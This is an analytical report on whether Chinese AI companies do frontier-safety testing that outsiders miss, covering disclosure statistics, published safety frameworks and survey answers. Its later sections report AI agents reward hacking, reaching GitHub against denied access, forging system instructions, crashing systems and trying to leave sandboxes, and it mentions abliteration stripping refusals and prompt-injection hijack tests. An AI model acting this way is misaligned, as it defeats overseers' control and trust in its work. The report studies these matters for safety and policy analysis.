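# Whether Chinese AI Companies Do Frontier-Safety Work That Western Observers Do Not See

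## What the claim says and what would count as evidence

Frontier safety is work on the severe risks of the most capable AI models. A model might help someone make a biological or chemical weapon or carry out a cyberattack. It might also deceive its testers or escape human control. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind publish some of their work on these risks when they launch major models, often in a system card, a document that reports a model's capabilities, safety tests and safeguards. Outsiders find little comparable material from Chinese developers. The research firm SemiAnalysis found published safety results for only 3.6% of Chinese model releases, according to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*. No Chinese company got more than a D- overall in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026).

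The invisible-work hypothesis is the claim that Chinese AI developers do substantial frontier-safety work that Western observers do not see. According to the hypothesis, observers miss this work because it is written in Chinese, kept inside the company, submitted to regulators, or published under a university's name.

Much of the disagreement is about what to infer when a company doesn't report safety work. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its V3.2 model in December 2025, Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* pointed out that the system card mentioned no pre-launch safety evaluation. The newsletter allowed that DeepSeek might have run tests without disclosing them, "but we have no way to know". It still argued that the lack of transparency strengthened the case for US controls on chip exports.

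*Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) gives two rather different accounts of the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology, thinks that foreigners who kept asking where China's AI safety institute was may have asked the wrong question, because China spreads the work across a network of laboratories, governance institutes and standards bodies. Alvin Wang Graylin reports that the leading labs generally treat safety as a compliance obligation, and that loss of control is largely absent from their priorities. These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because Triolo's evidence is mostly about institutes and Graylin's is about companies. The invisible-work hypothesis is about companies, so the network Triolo describes supports it only where developers themselves take part.

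### The companies

Seven developers recur in the dispute. DeepSeek, a start-up that is now partly state-owned by Graylin's account, is known for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone may download and run. Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud group, makes the Qwen models, which had more than 100,000 derivatives on the hosting site Hugging Face by March 2026, according to Luong's *Two Loops* (2026). Z.ai (Zhipu) makes the GLM models, and its next flagship, GLM-5.5, has missed its expected November 2026 release (VOA, *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models*, 2026). Moonshot makes Kimi, whose July 2026 version, K3, intensified a debate in Washington about restricting Chinese models (Just Security, *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models*, 2026). ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, makes the Doubao models, and Tencent, the owner of WeChat, makes the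 Hunyuan models, according to Lynskey's *LLM History Series*. MiniMax is a smaller start-up whose recent models include M2 and M3.

Most of these companies release open weights, but not for every model. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Alibaba withheld the weights of its latest flagship Qwen model. When weights are open, anyone can strip the safeguards from a downloaded model, which makes testing before release more important. Anyone can also test the model without the developer's help or knowledge, so a safety test of a Chinese model does not show that a Chinese company did any testing.

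### Frontier safety and content safety

China's binding rules deal mainly with content safety rather than frontier safety. Content safety is work to stop a model from producing illegal, politically forbidden or offensive output. According to the China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese media and political language, a standard that took effect in November 2025 requires developers to keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, update it at least once a month, and guard against 31 listed risks, with violations of "core socialist values" at the top. Sample questions marketed as a supplement to the standard test whether a model treats Taiwan's democratization as "undermining national unity". Before a developer can legally launch a model, it must also complete a filing (备案), a registration with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator.

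Some items on such lists are not political. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) notes that an earlier standard also covers algorithmic bias, disclosure of personal information and copyright infringement, which regulators worry about everywhere. But these are not frontier risks either, and a company could pass all of these checks without learning whether its model can help with a weapon.

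The policy summary that DeepSeek published on 3 December 2026 is an example of frontier safety. It covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control, according to 程's *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (2026). If a new model matches or beats the strongest existing open-weight model, DeepSeek must evaluate it with its guardrails off before releasing the weights, as IT之家's *DeepSeek 发布开源 AI 风险管控文件* explains. This evaluation is meant to show what the model could do for an attacker, while the question bank is meant to show what it will say to an ordinary user.

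### How *anquan* confuses the two

Chinese has one word, *anquan* (安全), for both "safety" and "security", so translators have to choose between them. One Chinese standard has "security" in the English title its drafters gave it, but CSET's translation, *Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service*, uses "safety" in most places. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) explains that "AI safety" has become a common umbrella term in English for concern about catastrophic risks. An English reader who sees "AI safety" in a translated document may therefore read more concern about those risks into it than the Chinese expresses.

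The AI Safety Commitments (人工智能安全承诺), which seventeen Chinese companies including DeepSeek signed in December 2024, show how this leads to overcounting. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment (2025) saw in them a "surprising consensus" between Chinese and American developers on the need for safeguards. The China Media Project disputes this reading. It points out that ten of the seventeen signatories contributed to the content-safety standard. It adds that red-teaming, which the pledge mentions and which normally means deliberately trying to make a model misbehave, amounts in that standard to running through the question bank. This is a good reason not to treat the pledge's title or its mention of red-teaming as evidence of frontier-safety work, but a weaker reason to conclude that the signatories had only content in mind, because a company can help write a censorship standard and also test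 for weapons risks. Whether a given test counts as frontier-safety work depends on the capability it measures.

A reader might also make the opposite mistake, taking *anquan* to mean "security" and skipping anything from TC260, China's cybersecurity standards committee, because they assume it concerns networks and data. *Emergency response measures for catastrophic AI risk* notes that TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework names help with weapons of mass destruction and "rogue replication", in which a model copies itself outside human control. A keyword search for *anquan* would bring up a lot of material on content and could easily miss DeepSeek's December policy. The policy's title doesn't contain the word and refers instead to "systemic risk" (系统性风险), which the document treats as another name for "frontier risk".

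### Four versions of the claim

The simplest version is that developers publish the work in Chinese and few outsiders read it. If so, a researcher who reads Chinese should find dangerous-capability evaluations (tests of whether a model can do something severely harmful) with results for named models and no English counterpart. These might appear on company websites or in technical reports, journals and standards documents. This version is the easiest to refute, because it would be much less likely if a thorough search with the right vocabulary turned up only work on content safety, or only papers that also exist in English. Expressions of concern about AI risk don't support it, because they are evidence about the Chinese debate rather than about what any company tests. For example, Colville's *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity* describes a September 2026 article in which Zeng Yi, who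 directs a safety institute under the Beijing municipal government, warned Communist Party officials about catastrophic risks from superintelligent AI.

Another version of the claim is that developers test their models internally and never publish the results. Colville writes that many Chinese labs "withhold details of their internal safety tests", which presupposes that they run some. Researchers can't see such tests directly, but a testing programme should leave other evidence, such as safety staff and job advertisements, passing remarks in technical papers, delays or design changes before a launch, and perhaps models whose safeguards hold up well when outsiders attack them. It may also leave internal records. Under the top tier of DeepSeek's policy, the company may not release a model's weights unless it has recorded internally a sufficient margin between the remaining risk and its red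 lines. If DeepSeek follows that rule, it will have records that outsiders may never read, but the rule alone does not show that the company follows it.

The internal version of the claim is also the hardest to disprove, because its defenders can attribute any silence to secrecy. To be testable, it has to predict traces that the work would leave, and the absence of all of them should count against it. Visits to the companies are unlikely to settle the question. Lingua Sinica's *Notes from a Trip to China's AI Labs* reports that the visitors met only a few people at each company and could not tell how representative they were.

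Developers might instead do the work for the state. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* cites the legal scholar Zhang Linghan, who says that Chinese frontier regulation depends mainly on researchers' ethical conduct and "timely reporting to the government". Ministries could then hold information that the public lacks. If so, regulators or state institutes such as the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) would ask developers for dangerous-capability evaluations, and rules, test catalogues or certificates would show it. Test catalogues that cover only content, or rules that leave dangerous capabilities to the developer's discretion, would count against this explanation. A completed filing is evidence of content testing but gives almost no information about weapons or loss of control.

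The China AI Safety and Development Association describes itself as China's counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes, but its Chinese name (given in Carnegie Endowment 2025) translates as a "research network" for AI development and safety. The existence of a network does not show that any of its members test models.

Finally, the work may appear under a partner's name. In at least one clear case, DeepSeek commissioned the safety organisation Concordia AI (安远AI) to assess its V4-Pro model, and Concordia published the assessment on 25 November 2026, as 程 reports. Anyone who searched only DeepSeek's publications would have missed it. If this is a general pattern, safety papers from universities and state laboratories should show company involvement through co-authors, funding, or access to a model before release. Papers based only on downloaded weights would not be evidence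 of the pattern.

The Shanghai AI Laboratory is hard to classify because it trains its own large models and also evaluates other developers' models. Its safety research is in one sense a developer's work, but we can infer little from it about Alibaba or Moonshot. Triolo finds little public evidence that the laboratory has legal authority to demand pre-launch access to other developers' proprietary models.

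### The rival explanation

The alternative to all four versions is that the work is mostly absent, and developers do little beyond what the content rules require. Graylin reports that developers already find those rules burdensome, and several people told him that labs short of computing power are more likely to cut corners. (These people were also arguing against US chip controls, so they had a reason to say this.) If the work is mostly absent, Chinese-language sources should contain about as little on dangerous capabilities as English ones, safety staff should work mainly on compliance and moderation, and partners' papers should show little company involvement. Solid evidence that a testing programme was running before anyone disclosed it would count against this explanation.

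Finding no published results does little by itself to separate the rival explanation from the internal version, because a company that tests in secret and a company that does not test would both publish nothing. It is stronger evidence against the version in which the work is public in Chinese, provided that someone has searched properly.

The answer may also differ between companies and over time. DeepSeek's policy of December 2026 does not establish what the company did before releasing V3.2 a year earlier. "Substantial" needs a threshold, because otherwise the two sides could agree on every fact and still disagree about the claim. A reasonable threshold is that a developer tests each flagship model for dangerous capabilities before launch, and that a bad result can delay or change the launch. A single paper or commissioned assessment would not meet that threshold, but it would contradict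 the claim that there was no work at all.

### Hidden, unread and uncounted work

It also matters whether observers miss something because it is hidden or because they have not read it. Internal test results and confidential reports to a ministry are hidden, and translation will not reveal them. Other work is public, and observers could learn about it just by reading more. *Understanding the state of frontier AI in China*, a post written for readers of the forum LessWrong, says that most of them know Chinese AI "only vaguely", and asks which part of each Chinese company works on alignment, "whatever they may call it". Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* profiles three scientists who have spoken up about safety but have had less Western coverage than some others.

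Outsiders have also read some material without counting it. Arab48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026) explains that SemiAnalysis required a quantitative result or a substantive conclusion about a particular model. SemiAnalysis left out general statements that a company evaluates its models, such as those in DeepSeek's public documentation, and did not extend a main model's results to its other sizes and versions. Leaving out general statements seems sensible, since outsiders can't check them, but the resulting figure measures what outsiders can verify, and SemiAnalysis warned that finding no result does not prove that there was no test. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) has a similar caveat. Its grades depend partly on how far companies regulate themselves and disclose what they do, and the institute considers both habits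 "far less prominent in Chinese corporate culture". A count of DeepSeek's safety work could include or exclude the Concordia assessment, depending on whether the rules accept a result that someone other than the developer published.

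## How much safety testing Chinese developers publish

The SemiAnalysis review, which Reuters reported in October 2026, covers 857 models that nine Chinese companies released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. The nine are the seven developers introduced above plus Baidu, the search company, and StepFun, a start-up. The table's figures come from The Indian Express, which carried the Reuters story, except the 22 and the 13, which are calculated by subtraction.

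| What SemiAnalysis found for a release | Releases | Share of 857 |
|---|---|---|
| A safety result for that model, at or before launch | 9 | 1.1% |
| A safety result for that model, only after launch | 22 | 2.6% |
| No safety disclosure | 813 | 94.9% |
| Neither a result nor "no disclosure" | 13 | 1.5% |

The first two rows make up the 31 releases behind the headline figure of 3.6%. Reuters did not explain the last row, but SemiAnalysis distinguished results from general claims about testing, so the 13 releases probably came with some statement about safety but no qualifying result. If so, developers seldom made even a general safety claim when they released a model.

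The difference between 9 and 31 matters most for open-weight models. A company that discovers a problem in a hosted model after launch can add safeguards or withdraw the model, but nobody can recall weights that people have already downloaded. Transformer made this argument about DeepSeek's V3.2, though it said the model was probably not capable enough to be dangerous. It still called for testing before release, arguing that some later model will be dangerous and developers need to find that out before they publish it.

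### What counted as a disclosure

SemiAnalysis first listed 741 models built for products and 116 research models, according to Arab48. It recorded each model's release date, its licence and whether its weights were available. The researchers then searched model cards, launch notes and technical reports for safety results.

A result had to give a number or a substantive conclusion about a particular model and be about safety in a fairly broad sense. Qualifying topics included harmful output, toxicity, privacy, refusals, dangerous capabilities and resistance to jailbreaks (prompts that get a model past its safeguards).

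DeepSeek's general documentation did not qualify as published safety testing. The company says it assesses safety and runs red-team tests throughout development, according to Mint's *How is China guarding its AI models?* That statement does not show whether V3.2 was safer than the model before it, or whether DeepSeek tested if either model would help someone with weapons.

The rule requires strong evidence but accepts a wide range of safety topics. A toxicity score counts as much as a test of whether a model can help make a pathogen, so a release could be counted among the 31 with content-safety results alone. The number of releases with published frontier-safety results is therefore at most 31 and may be much lower.

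SemiAnalysis also reported that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with public dangerous-capability tests spanning cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks. This is a demanding standard, because a developer that published only a thorough cyber evaluation would not meet it. The finding bears more directly on frontier safety than the 3.6% figure does, and is much closer to what people usually mean when they say that Chinese companies don't publish safety tests.

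The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found a similar gap when it compared its own measurements of Z.ai's GLM-5.2 with the results Z.ai had published. CAISI tested agent security by checking whether instructions hidden in an email, a calendar event or a document could hijack the model, and noted that Z.ai had reported no results in this area.

### How sizes and variants lower the percentage

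SemiAnalysis does not apply a main model's results to its other sizes and versions, which can lower the percentage a good deal. If a company releases a model in eight sizes and publishes a safety evaluation of only the largest, it is counted as having results for one release in eight, or 12.5%, even though it has reported on its most capable model.

The rule is too harsh on dangerous-capability evaluations but about right for tests of safeguards. Smaller versions can usually do less, so a finding that the largest model gives no useful help with a weapon is reasonable evidence about the rest. But a jailbreak that fails on the largest model may still work on a smaller one. Arab48 reports that SemiAnalysis itself warned against using the companies' percentages to rank them on safety, because companies name model sizes and versions differently.

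Leaving out the research models makes little difference. Even if all 31 results belonged to the 741 product models, the share with results would rise only to 4.2%, and the share with results at or before launch only to 1.2%.

A percentage for flagship models alone would be more useful, but the published figures do not separate flagships from the rest. As a rough estimate, two flagships a year from each company would come to about 100 over the period. If all 31 results were for those models, the share would reach its maximum of 31%, or 9% counting only results published at or before launch. The 3.6% may therefore greatly understate how often the companies publish something about their most important models, but most flagships would still have no result.

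The figure is also harder to interpret because it covers a long period. A model from 2021 counts as much as one from 2026, though early models were far less capable and developers had less reason to test whether they could help with weapons. The press accounts give no figures by year, so the record may have improved recently without the average showing it.

### The missing American figure

The review did not cover internal tests and, as Reuters reporter Baptista points out, gave no comparable figure for American developers. The 3.6% figure shows that Chinese companies publish little, but not how far behind American companies they are.

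There seems to be no count of American releases by SemiAnalysis's rule, but the percentage would probably be well below 100. Google and Meta have also released many models in several sizes, and The Indian Express credits OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind with safety documents for only "some" major launches. The 3.6% figure covers all Chinese releases, so comparing it with the system cards of a few American flagships would be a mistake.

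The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) grades American and Chinese companies on the same questions. Its December edition found that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind scored substantially higher than xAI, Z.ai, Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud. All five companies in the lower group had major gaps in disclosing risk assessments. Two of them, xAI and Meta, are American, so nationality explains only part of the difference in disclosure.

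*Emergency response measures for catastrophic AI risk* is harsher, describing all of China's frontier AI companies as having worse safety and transparency practices than "even xAI". The index supports this on one point. DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud had not published a safety framework, a policy on which dangerous capabilities a company tests for and what it will do when they appear, according to Asia Financial's *Chinese Firms Fare Worst As Study Finds AI Majors Fail Safety Test*. The article names no American company with the same gap.

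The index also gave Chinese companies some credit that did not depend on test results. Its reviewers thought that China's binding rules on content labelling and incident reporting, and its voluntary national risk-management standards, gave Chinese companies a stronger baseline of accountability on some indicators than Western companies had.

But SemiAnalysis noted that binding Chinese rules mainly govern applications and their effects on users, and do not require developers to carry out or publish risk assessments based on what a model can do. The newest guidance, TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), goes further in the risks it names. Its preface says that AI already shows signs of improving itself and that its development may outrun human prediction and control, and the main text warns of models that deceive evaluators and conceal their capabilities. Even so, SemiAnalysis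 found no mandatory duties in it that depend on a model's capabilities. Chinese developers that publish dangerous-capability evaluations therefore do so voluntarily.

### Which developers have published a safety framework

As of late 2026, DeepSeek appears to be the only one of the seven developers with a published safety framework. Z.ai and Moonshot have published parts of a framework, tied to particular releases.

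Z.ai had promised a framework long before, when it signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the AI Seoul Summit in 2024. Signatories agreed to publish a framework for severe risks by the next summit, in February 2025. Z.ai later stated in its prospectus that it was the only Chinese AI company to have signed. *The Chinese lab getting serious about AI safety* (Inferential Gap, 2026) cites an accountability tracker, according to which Z.ai had provided no evidence by the deadline that it had implemented any of the commitments' five areas.

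In July 2025 Z.ai gave a partial explanation. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025) records the company's statement that it had an internal plan for the safety and control of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to do any intellectual task that a human can. Z.ai said it preferred not to release the plan because its models had not yet reached that level. This is a weak reason for keeping it private, since outsiders should be able to criticise it before anyone builds AGI. By December, according to Asia Financial, Z.ai had indicated that it was still developing a plan for existential risk. The two statements may concern different documents. If they concern the same one, the plan was less finished in July than the survey answer implied.

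Z.ai published much more about GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026. It said it would release the model in stages because the model's hacking skills could help attackers as well as defenders. Users of its coding products got access immediately. Selected security partners would then test the model in controlled settings, and access for outside software would follow. Z.ai would release the weights after finishing its safety evaluations and red-teaming. Inferential Gap believes this was the first time a Chinese developer had explicitly staged a release because of safety concerns.

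Z.ai also published cyber results for GLM-5.3, which had the top score on CyberGym, a benchmark for finding and confirming software vulnerabilities. On two benchmarks for exploiting vulnerabilities, it improved considerably on GLM-5.2 but remained well behind Anthropic's Mythos. Z.ai said the model had found nearly 2,500 vulnerabilities in real software, and opened a public ledger showing which of them the company had disclosed. Z.ai gave the model's cyber abilities as its reason for delaying the weights, which makes it more reasonable to count the scores as a dangerous-capability evaluation. Without that evidence, the reason for publishing them would be less clear, because a high CyberGym score is also a selling point and a company might publish it with no thought of safety.

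The plan had gaps. Z.ai's blog post indicated that the weights would follow two weeks after launch, which is hard to reconcile with waiting for the tests to finish. Inferential Gap would have preferred no fixed date. Z.ai's hosted service also has an outside classifier and a monitor that reads the model's reasoning to catch harmful cyber activity, but neither comes with the downloaded weights. For downloaded copies, the company relies on training the model to refuse abuse. Researchers have shown that a fairly cheap technique called abliteration, which finds and suppresses the internal patterns behind refusals, can disable much of that training. Z.ai did not say whether it would test GLM-5.3 after such a modification, and without that test its evaluation could miss what an attacker could do.

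Moonshot's disclosure came in October, after SemiAnalysis's cut-off date. The company removed cyber-related material from the training data and practice environments for Kimi K3.1 Pro, then compared the model with a similar version trained without these measures. On Moonshot's internal test of finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, the filtered model scored 81.0% and the unfiltered one 90.5%, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*. This result would probably meet SemiAnalysis's rule because it is a number for a named model, available at launch. It is also more informative than most published safety results because it measures the safeguard's effect. However, nobody outside the company had verified it, and it covers only cyber risk.

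The filtered model still outperformed its predecessor, so users who download the weights get a more capable hacking tool than Moonshot had offered before. Moonshot says it aims not to release open weights that "would extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". If "absolute frontier" includes closed models, Moonshot could release the world's strongest open-weight hacking model as long as a closed American model was stronger. The limit is much tighter if the phrase refers only to open models. The announcement came a week after Beijing proposed export controls on AI tools for generating malware, and Moonshot may have had those rules in mind as well as the risk itself.

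DeepSeek's December policy is more general, and it fits the definition of a safety framework because it lists the risks to test for and ties the release of weights to the outcome. A comparison with the strongest existing open-weight model triggers testing, which avoids the ambiguity in Moonshot's wording. However, the bar rises whenever any developer releases a stronger open model, whether or not that model was safe to release. The policy also doesn't supply missing results for any of the 857 models in SemiAnalysis's count, because it only commits DeepSeek to evaluating future models.

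Alibaba and Tencent have published documents with similar titles but different contents. Mint describes an AI-governance framework for Alibaba's Qwen based on principles such as reliability, privacy protection and human oversight, and a Tencent safety framework that covers data, algorithms and operations. Neither description mentions a dangerous capability that the company tests for or a result that would stop a release. None of these accounts describes ByteDance or MiniMax as having its own safety framework.

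## Traces of internal testing that was not published in full

Some Chinese companies without a published safety framework have mentioned their testing in a journal supplement, engineering papers, answers to a questionnaire, and an explanation for a delayed release. Most of these mentions give only part of a result, and several have little to do with severe risks.

### What DeepSeek has disclosed about its own tests

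DeepSeek published a fairly detailed safety evaluation in the supplement to its 2025 *Nature* paper on R1, its reasoning model. It tested R1 on public safety benchmarks and on its own questions, in many languages and against jailbreaks, and compared the results with those of other models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. DeepSeek concluded that R1 by itself was moderately safe, about as safe as a May 2024 version of GPT-4o. R1 did better with a separate risk-control system that screens conversations, but the downloadable weights do not include that system.

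These tests counted unsafe answers but did not measure how much R1 would help someone carry out an attack. DeepSeek had considered that problem, since the paper warns that a jailbroken R1 could produce plans for making explosives, that better reasoning makes such plans more workable, and that others could fine-tune away the model's protections. The paper came out in September 2025, about eight months after the weights, so it does not show that DeepSeek ran these tests before releasing them.

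DeepSeek also has a public document on how it trains its models. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report*, which grades the company's openness item by item, quotes DeepSeek as saying that its filters remove hate speech, pornography, violence, spam and possible copyright infringement, and that it combines algorithms with manual review to reduce bias. The Stanford graders gave DeepSeek credit for explaining what it does to the data and why, but not how. The list of filtered material does not mention biology, chemistry or the kind of cyber material that Moonshot later filtered out.

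The most direct claim of hidden frontier-safety work at DeepSeek comes from unnamed sources who told the South China Morning Post that the company had quietly completed a frontier-risk evaluation, according to Chang and Hsiao's *DeepSeek AI conducts undisclosed risk evaluation amid heightened Chinese regulatory scrutiny*. The evaluation's scope and timing remained unknown, and attempts to get a comment from DeepSeek failed. Chang and Hsiao call version 2.0 of China's AI Safety Governance Framework a recent update, which dates their article to the second half of 2025.

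If the report is right, DeepSeek has at least once done what the internal version of the invisible-work hypothesis predicts. But the sourcing is anonymous, and there are other reasons for caution. Chang and Hsiao describe the assessment as covering risks to "public safety and social stability", and in Chinese regulation "social stability" often means political content, so the evaluation may have been partly about content safety. The system card for V3.2, released in December 2025, mentioned no safety evaluation. Either DeepSeek had assessed only earlier models, or it chose not to mention the work.

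### Agents that cheat during training

The engineering papers of 2026 contain much more detail, mostly about reward hacking, in which an AI system gets a high score on a task without doing it as intended. Colville gives the example of an agent that OpenAI trained in 2016 to play a boat-racing game. The agent learned to circle in a lagoon and hit the same three targets, which scored more than finishing the race.

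Coding agents can cheat in a similar way. A developer gives the agent a faulty program and rewards the agent if its repaired version passes a set of tests. If someone has already published the repair, an agent that finds and copies it will also pass, and training makes copying more likely. The developer wanted a model that can fix software but gets one that is good at looking up answers, so every developer has a commercial reason to look for this behaviour, whatever it thinks about catastrophic risk.

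Colville, who compared the Chinese papers, considers DeepSeek the most forthcoming. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports that agents "frequently" attempted reward hacking or accidentally crashed their environment. Colville adds that a DeepSeek model reached the code-hosting site GitHub although the company had denied it access, tried to forge official system instructions, and brought down internal systems.

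DeepSeek responded mainly by containing its agents. They work in sandboxes, which are computing environments separated from other systems, and each sandbox has its own limits on what programs may do and what they may reach over the network. When an agent crashes its environment, DeepSeek counts the attempt as a failure and reports the crash to the training system, presumably so that training discourages such crashes.

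*DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes the platform that runs these sandboxes. One unit of the platform can run about three million sandboxes a day, according to United Daily News, a Taiwanese newspaper. DeepSeek treats the agents inside as untrustworthy because they may damage files, exhaust resources, interfere with other tasks or get answers by unintended routes. Huang, Tang and colleagues concede that no single mechanism can prevent all misbehaviour, so DeepSeek also monitors the agents to spot new problems.

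DeepSeek posted the paper publicly in September 2026, and more than 130 people signed it, including the company's founder, Liang Wenfeng. DIGITIMES covered it within days in *DeepSeek paper says AI agents are learning reward hacking during training* (2026). An outsider who read only safety documents could still miss the work, because DeepSeek presented it as computing infrastructure.

Xiaomi, an electronics company that makes the MiMo models, is not among the nine companies that SemiAnalysis counted. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes cases from five software repositories in which an agent cheated by looking for an existing fix. For each case, it gives the task, the agent's stated intention and its next action. Xiaomi had noticed this tendency in early experiments, so it added alignment examples to a middle stage of training and found that they improved the model's behaviour. Safety researchers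 also read agents' reasoning to look for deception, but Xiaomi applied the method here to the quality of coding rewards.

Other developers have disclosed less. According to Colville, Z.ai reported that its agents used their sandboxes' network access to look for answers outside the test. Moonshot wrote that Kimi K3 sometimes crashed its systems in early testing because more capable agents "explore more aggressively", but did not mention any tendency to leave the sandbox for answers. In August 2026, the US start-up Frontier Security tested K3 in a sandbox that mistakenly allowed access to some websites, and the model went straight to GitHub. Moonshot may have missed this behaviour or left it out. MiniMax disclosed reward hacking in mathematical proofs and in chatbot training, but did not say whether its agents had tried to get out of a sandbox. Colville's comparison does not cover ByteDance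 or Tencent.

### Alibaba's work on rewards and sandboxes

Alibaba's Qwen team treats the problem more generally in *The Verification Horizon* (2026). A verifier is whatever checks whether an agent has done its job, such as a set of tests. The team argues that every verifier is only a stand-in for what people want. As models become stronger, they get better at satisfying the stand-in without doing the job.

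The team studied four kinds of verifier: tests for general coding, a scoring guide for the visible parts of websites and apps, users' own responses for real-world tasks, and an automated agent for long tasks. Verifiers designed for the particular task suppressed reward hacking and raised benchmark scores. But the team concluded that no fixed reward stays effective as the model improves, so developers must keep improving the verifier along with the model. This is a substantive result about a problem that safety researchers also study, but a company that cared only about selling better coding agents would want to know it too.

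A later Alibaba paper is closer to a safety evaluation. In late September 2026, Alibaba Token Hub, the business group that includes the Qwen team, compared Qwen3.8 with models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Z.ai on whether they would try to leave a sandbox to obtain answers. According to Colville, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was the most inclined to try, and Qwen3.8 also tried. Alibaba had a competitive interest in the ranking, though it reported that its own model misbehaved. Alibaba did not measure whether any attempt succeeded, so the results are better evidence of what the models tend to do than of whether a sandbox would contain them.

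None of these papers discloses an agent that broke through a properly configured sandbox or caused a security incident at another organisation. Colville notes that no outside evaluator has found evidence of such an event either. He warns against treating technical papers as an incident-reporting system, since each company decides what goes into them. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, for example, Hugging Face disclosed the attack first, and OpenAI gave its account later.

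### What Z.ai told the Future of Life Institute

Z.ai's answers to the Future of Life Institute's surveys are the fullest description any Chinese developer has given of its internal safety practices. In July 2025, the institute had responses from only OpenAI, xAI and Z.ai, then called Zhipu AI. DeepSeek, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta had not answered. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai responded for the 2026 edition, while DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud did not.

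In its 2026 answers to the Future of Life Institute about testing before release, Z.ai said it had commissioned no independent organisation to test its most capable model for dangerous capabilities. It also said it had run its final round of safety evaluations on the same version it released. This implies that Z.ai runs such a round, although the question was worded as if it did. The form listed GLM-4.6 as Z.ai's model, but some other companies answered about newer models than the form listed, so it is unclear which version Z.ai meant.

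In its most surprising answer, Z.ai reported testing its current model with task-specific fine-tuning in one area, "Deceptive alignment / Autonomy". In this kind of test, a developer trains a model to be good at a dangerous task to find out what it could do if someone else trained it that way. Deceptive alignment means that a model only appears to share its developers' aims.

OpenAI and Anthropic answered that they had done no such fine-tuning on their current models. OpenAI said it considered other tests appropriate for a model whose weights it does not release, and that it had fine-tuned its open-weight gpt-oss on biological and cyber tasks. The method is especially relevant to Z.ai, which does release weights. But Z.ai did not tick biological, chemical or cyber risks, where it is easiest to imagine someone retraining the model to misuse it. A ticked box also doesn't show what the company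 trained the model to do or what it found.

Z.ai also said it has formal risk management for broad internal use of its models, with less strict requirements than for public release. This matters because a model can cause harm inside a company before any public launch. The risk management covers cyberattacks, automated AI research, situational awareness (a model's understanding of its own circumstances, such as whether it is being tested) and scheming (covertly pursuing aims of its own). Z.ai also said that it logs all internal use for at least 30 days, analyses it for abnormal activity, and monitors outputs live so that suspicious ones can be changed automatically.

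These answers are hard to reconcile with Z.ai's description of its staff. When asked about teams that focus mainly on technical safety research, Z.ai listed one, a Safety Center with "10+" technical staff. The center's stated mission is immediate product safety, including jailbreak prevention and safety classifiers. The form asked companies to distinguish such work from longer-term research, and Z.ai did not list any longer-term research. Model developers outside the Safety Center may test for scheming, but Z.ai did not say who does this testing.

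Z.ai claimed every emergency-response capability on the form. It said it can return a deployed model to an earlier version worldwide within 12 hours and quickly restrict what a model may do, and that it has tested both abilities within the past year. It also said it has held at least one live drill, has a written response plan with a named incident commander and a round-the-clock rota, and has 24-hour contacts with government agencies for particular kinds of risk. This would be a serious system for a hosted service, but it would help much less with weights that people have already downloaded.

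Z.ai said it had a written policy to notify a regulator if testing shows that a model exceeds the company's threshold for unacceptable risk. OpenAI said it had no such policy. But Z.ai had published no safety framework, so outsiders could not tell where the threshold was or whether any model had come near it. Z.ai still had not published its plan for keeping AGI under control either. It had changed its explanation for this, and now said that the field was moving quickly and the solutions remained uncertain.

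Nobody outside Z.ai appears to have verified its account of its tests, monitoring or drills. The institute credited the company with "some meaningful incident-response infrastructure" and with reducing threats from internal deployment, but its reviewers still gave Z.ai an F for risk assessment. Z.ai had an incentive to present itself well because its answers contributed to a public grade. Some of those answers were unflattering, which makes it less likely that the company just ticked whatever looked best. The answers are reasonable evidence that some internal safety work exists, but weak evidence of its quality.

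### The decision behind GLM-5.3's delay

Z.ai's staged release of GLM-5.3, two months after the institute stopped collecting evidence, gives a clearer view of an actual release decision. Z.ai delayed the weights by two weeks and said it would use that time to test and strengthen its controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

Z.ai must have made some judgement about the risk before it announced the model. It already had cyber scores, a plan for vetted partners and a ledger, since withdrawn, of vulnerabilities in 269 open-source projects, as reported in eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. It could hardly have assembled all this on launch day. Z.ai offered some users hosted access immediately, so it must also have concluded that downloadable weights posed a greater risk than access through its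 own service.

Z.ai gave outside partners time with the model before anyone could download it, which goes beyond what it had reported in the survey. That holds even if the delay was partly promotional. A warning that a model is dangerously good at hacking also advertises it, and waiting two weeks sacrifices little.

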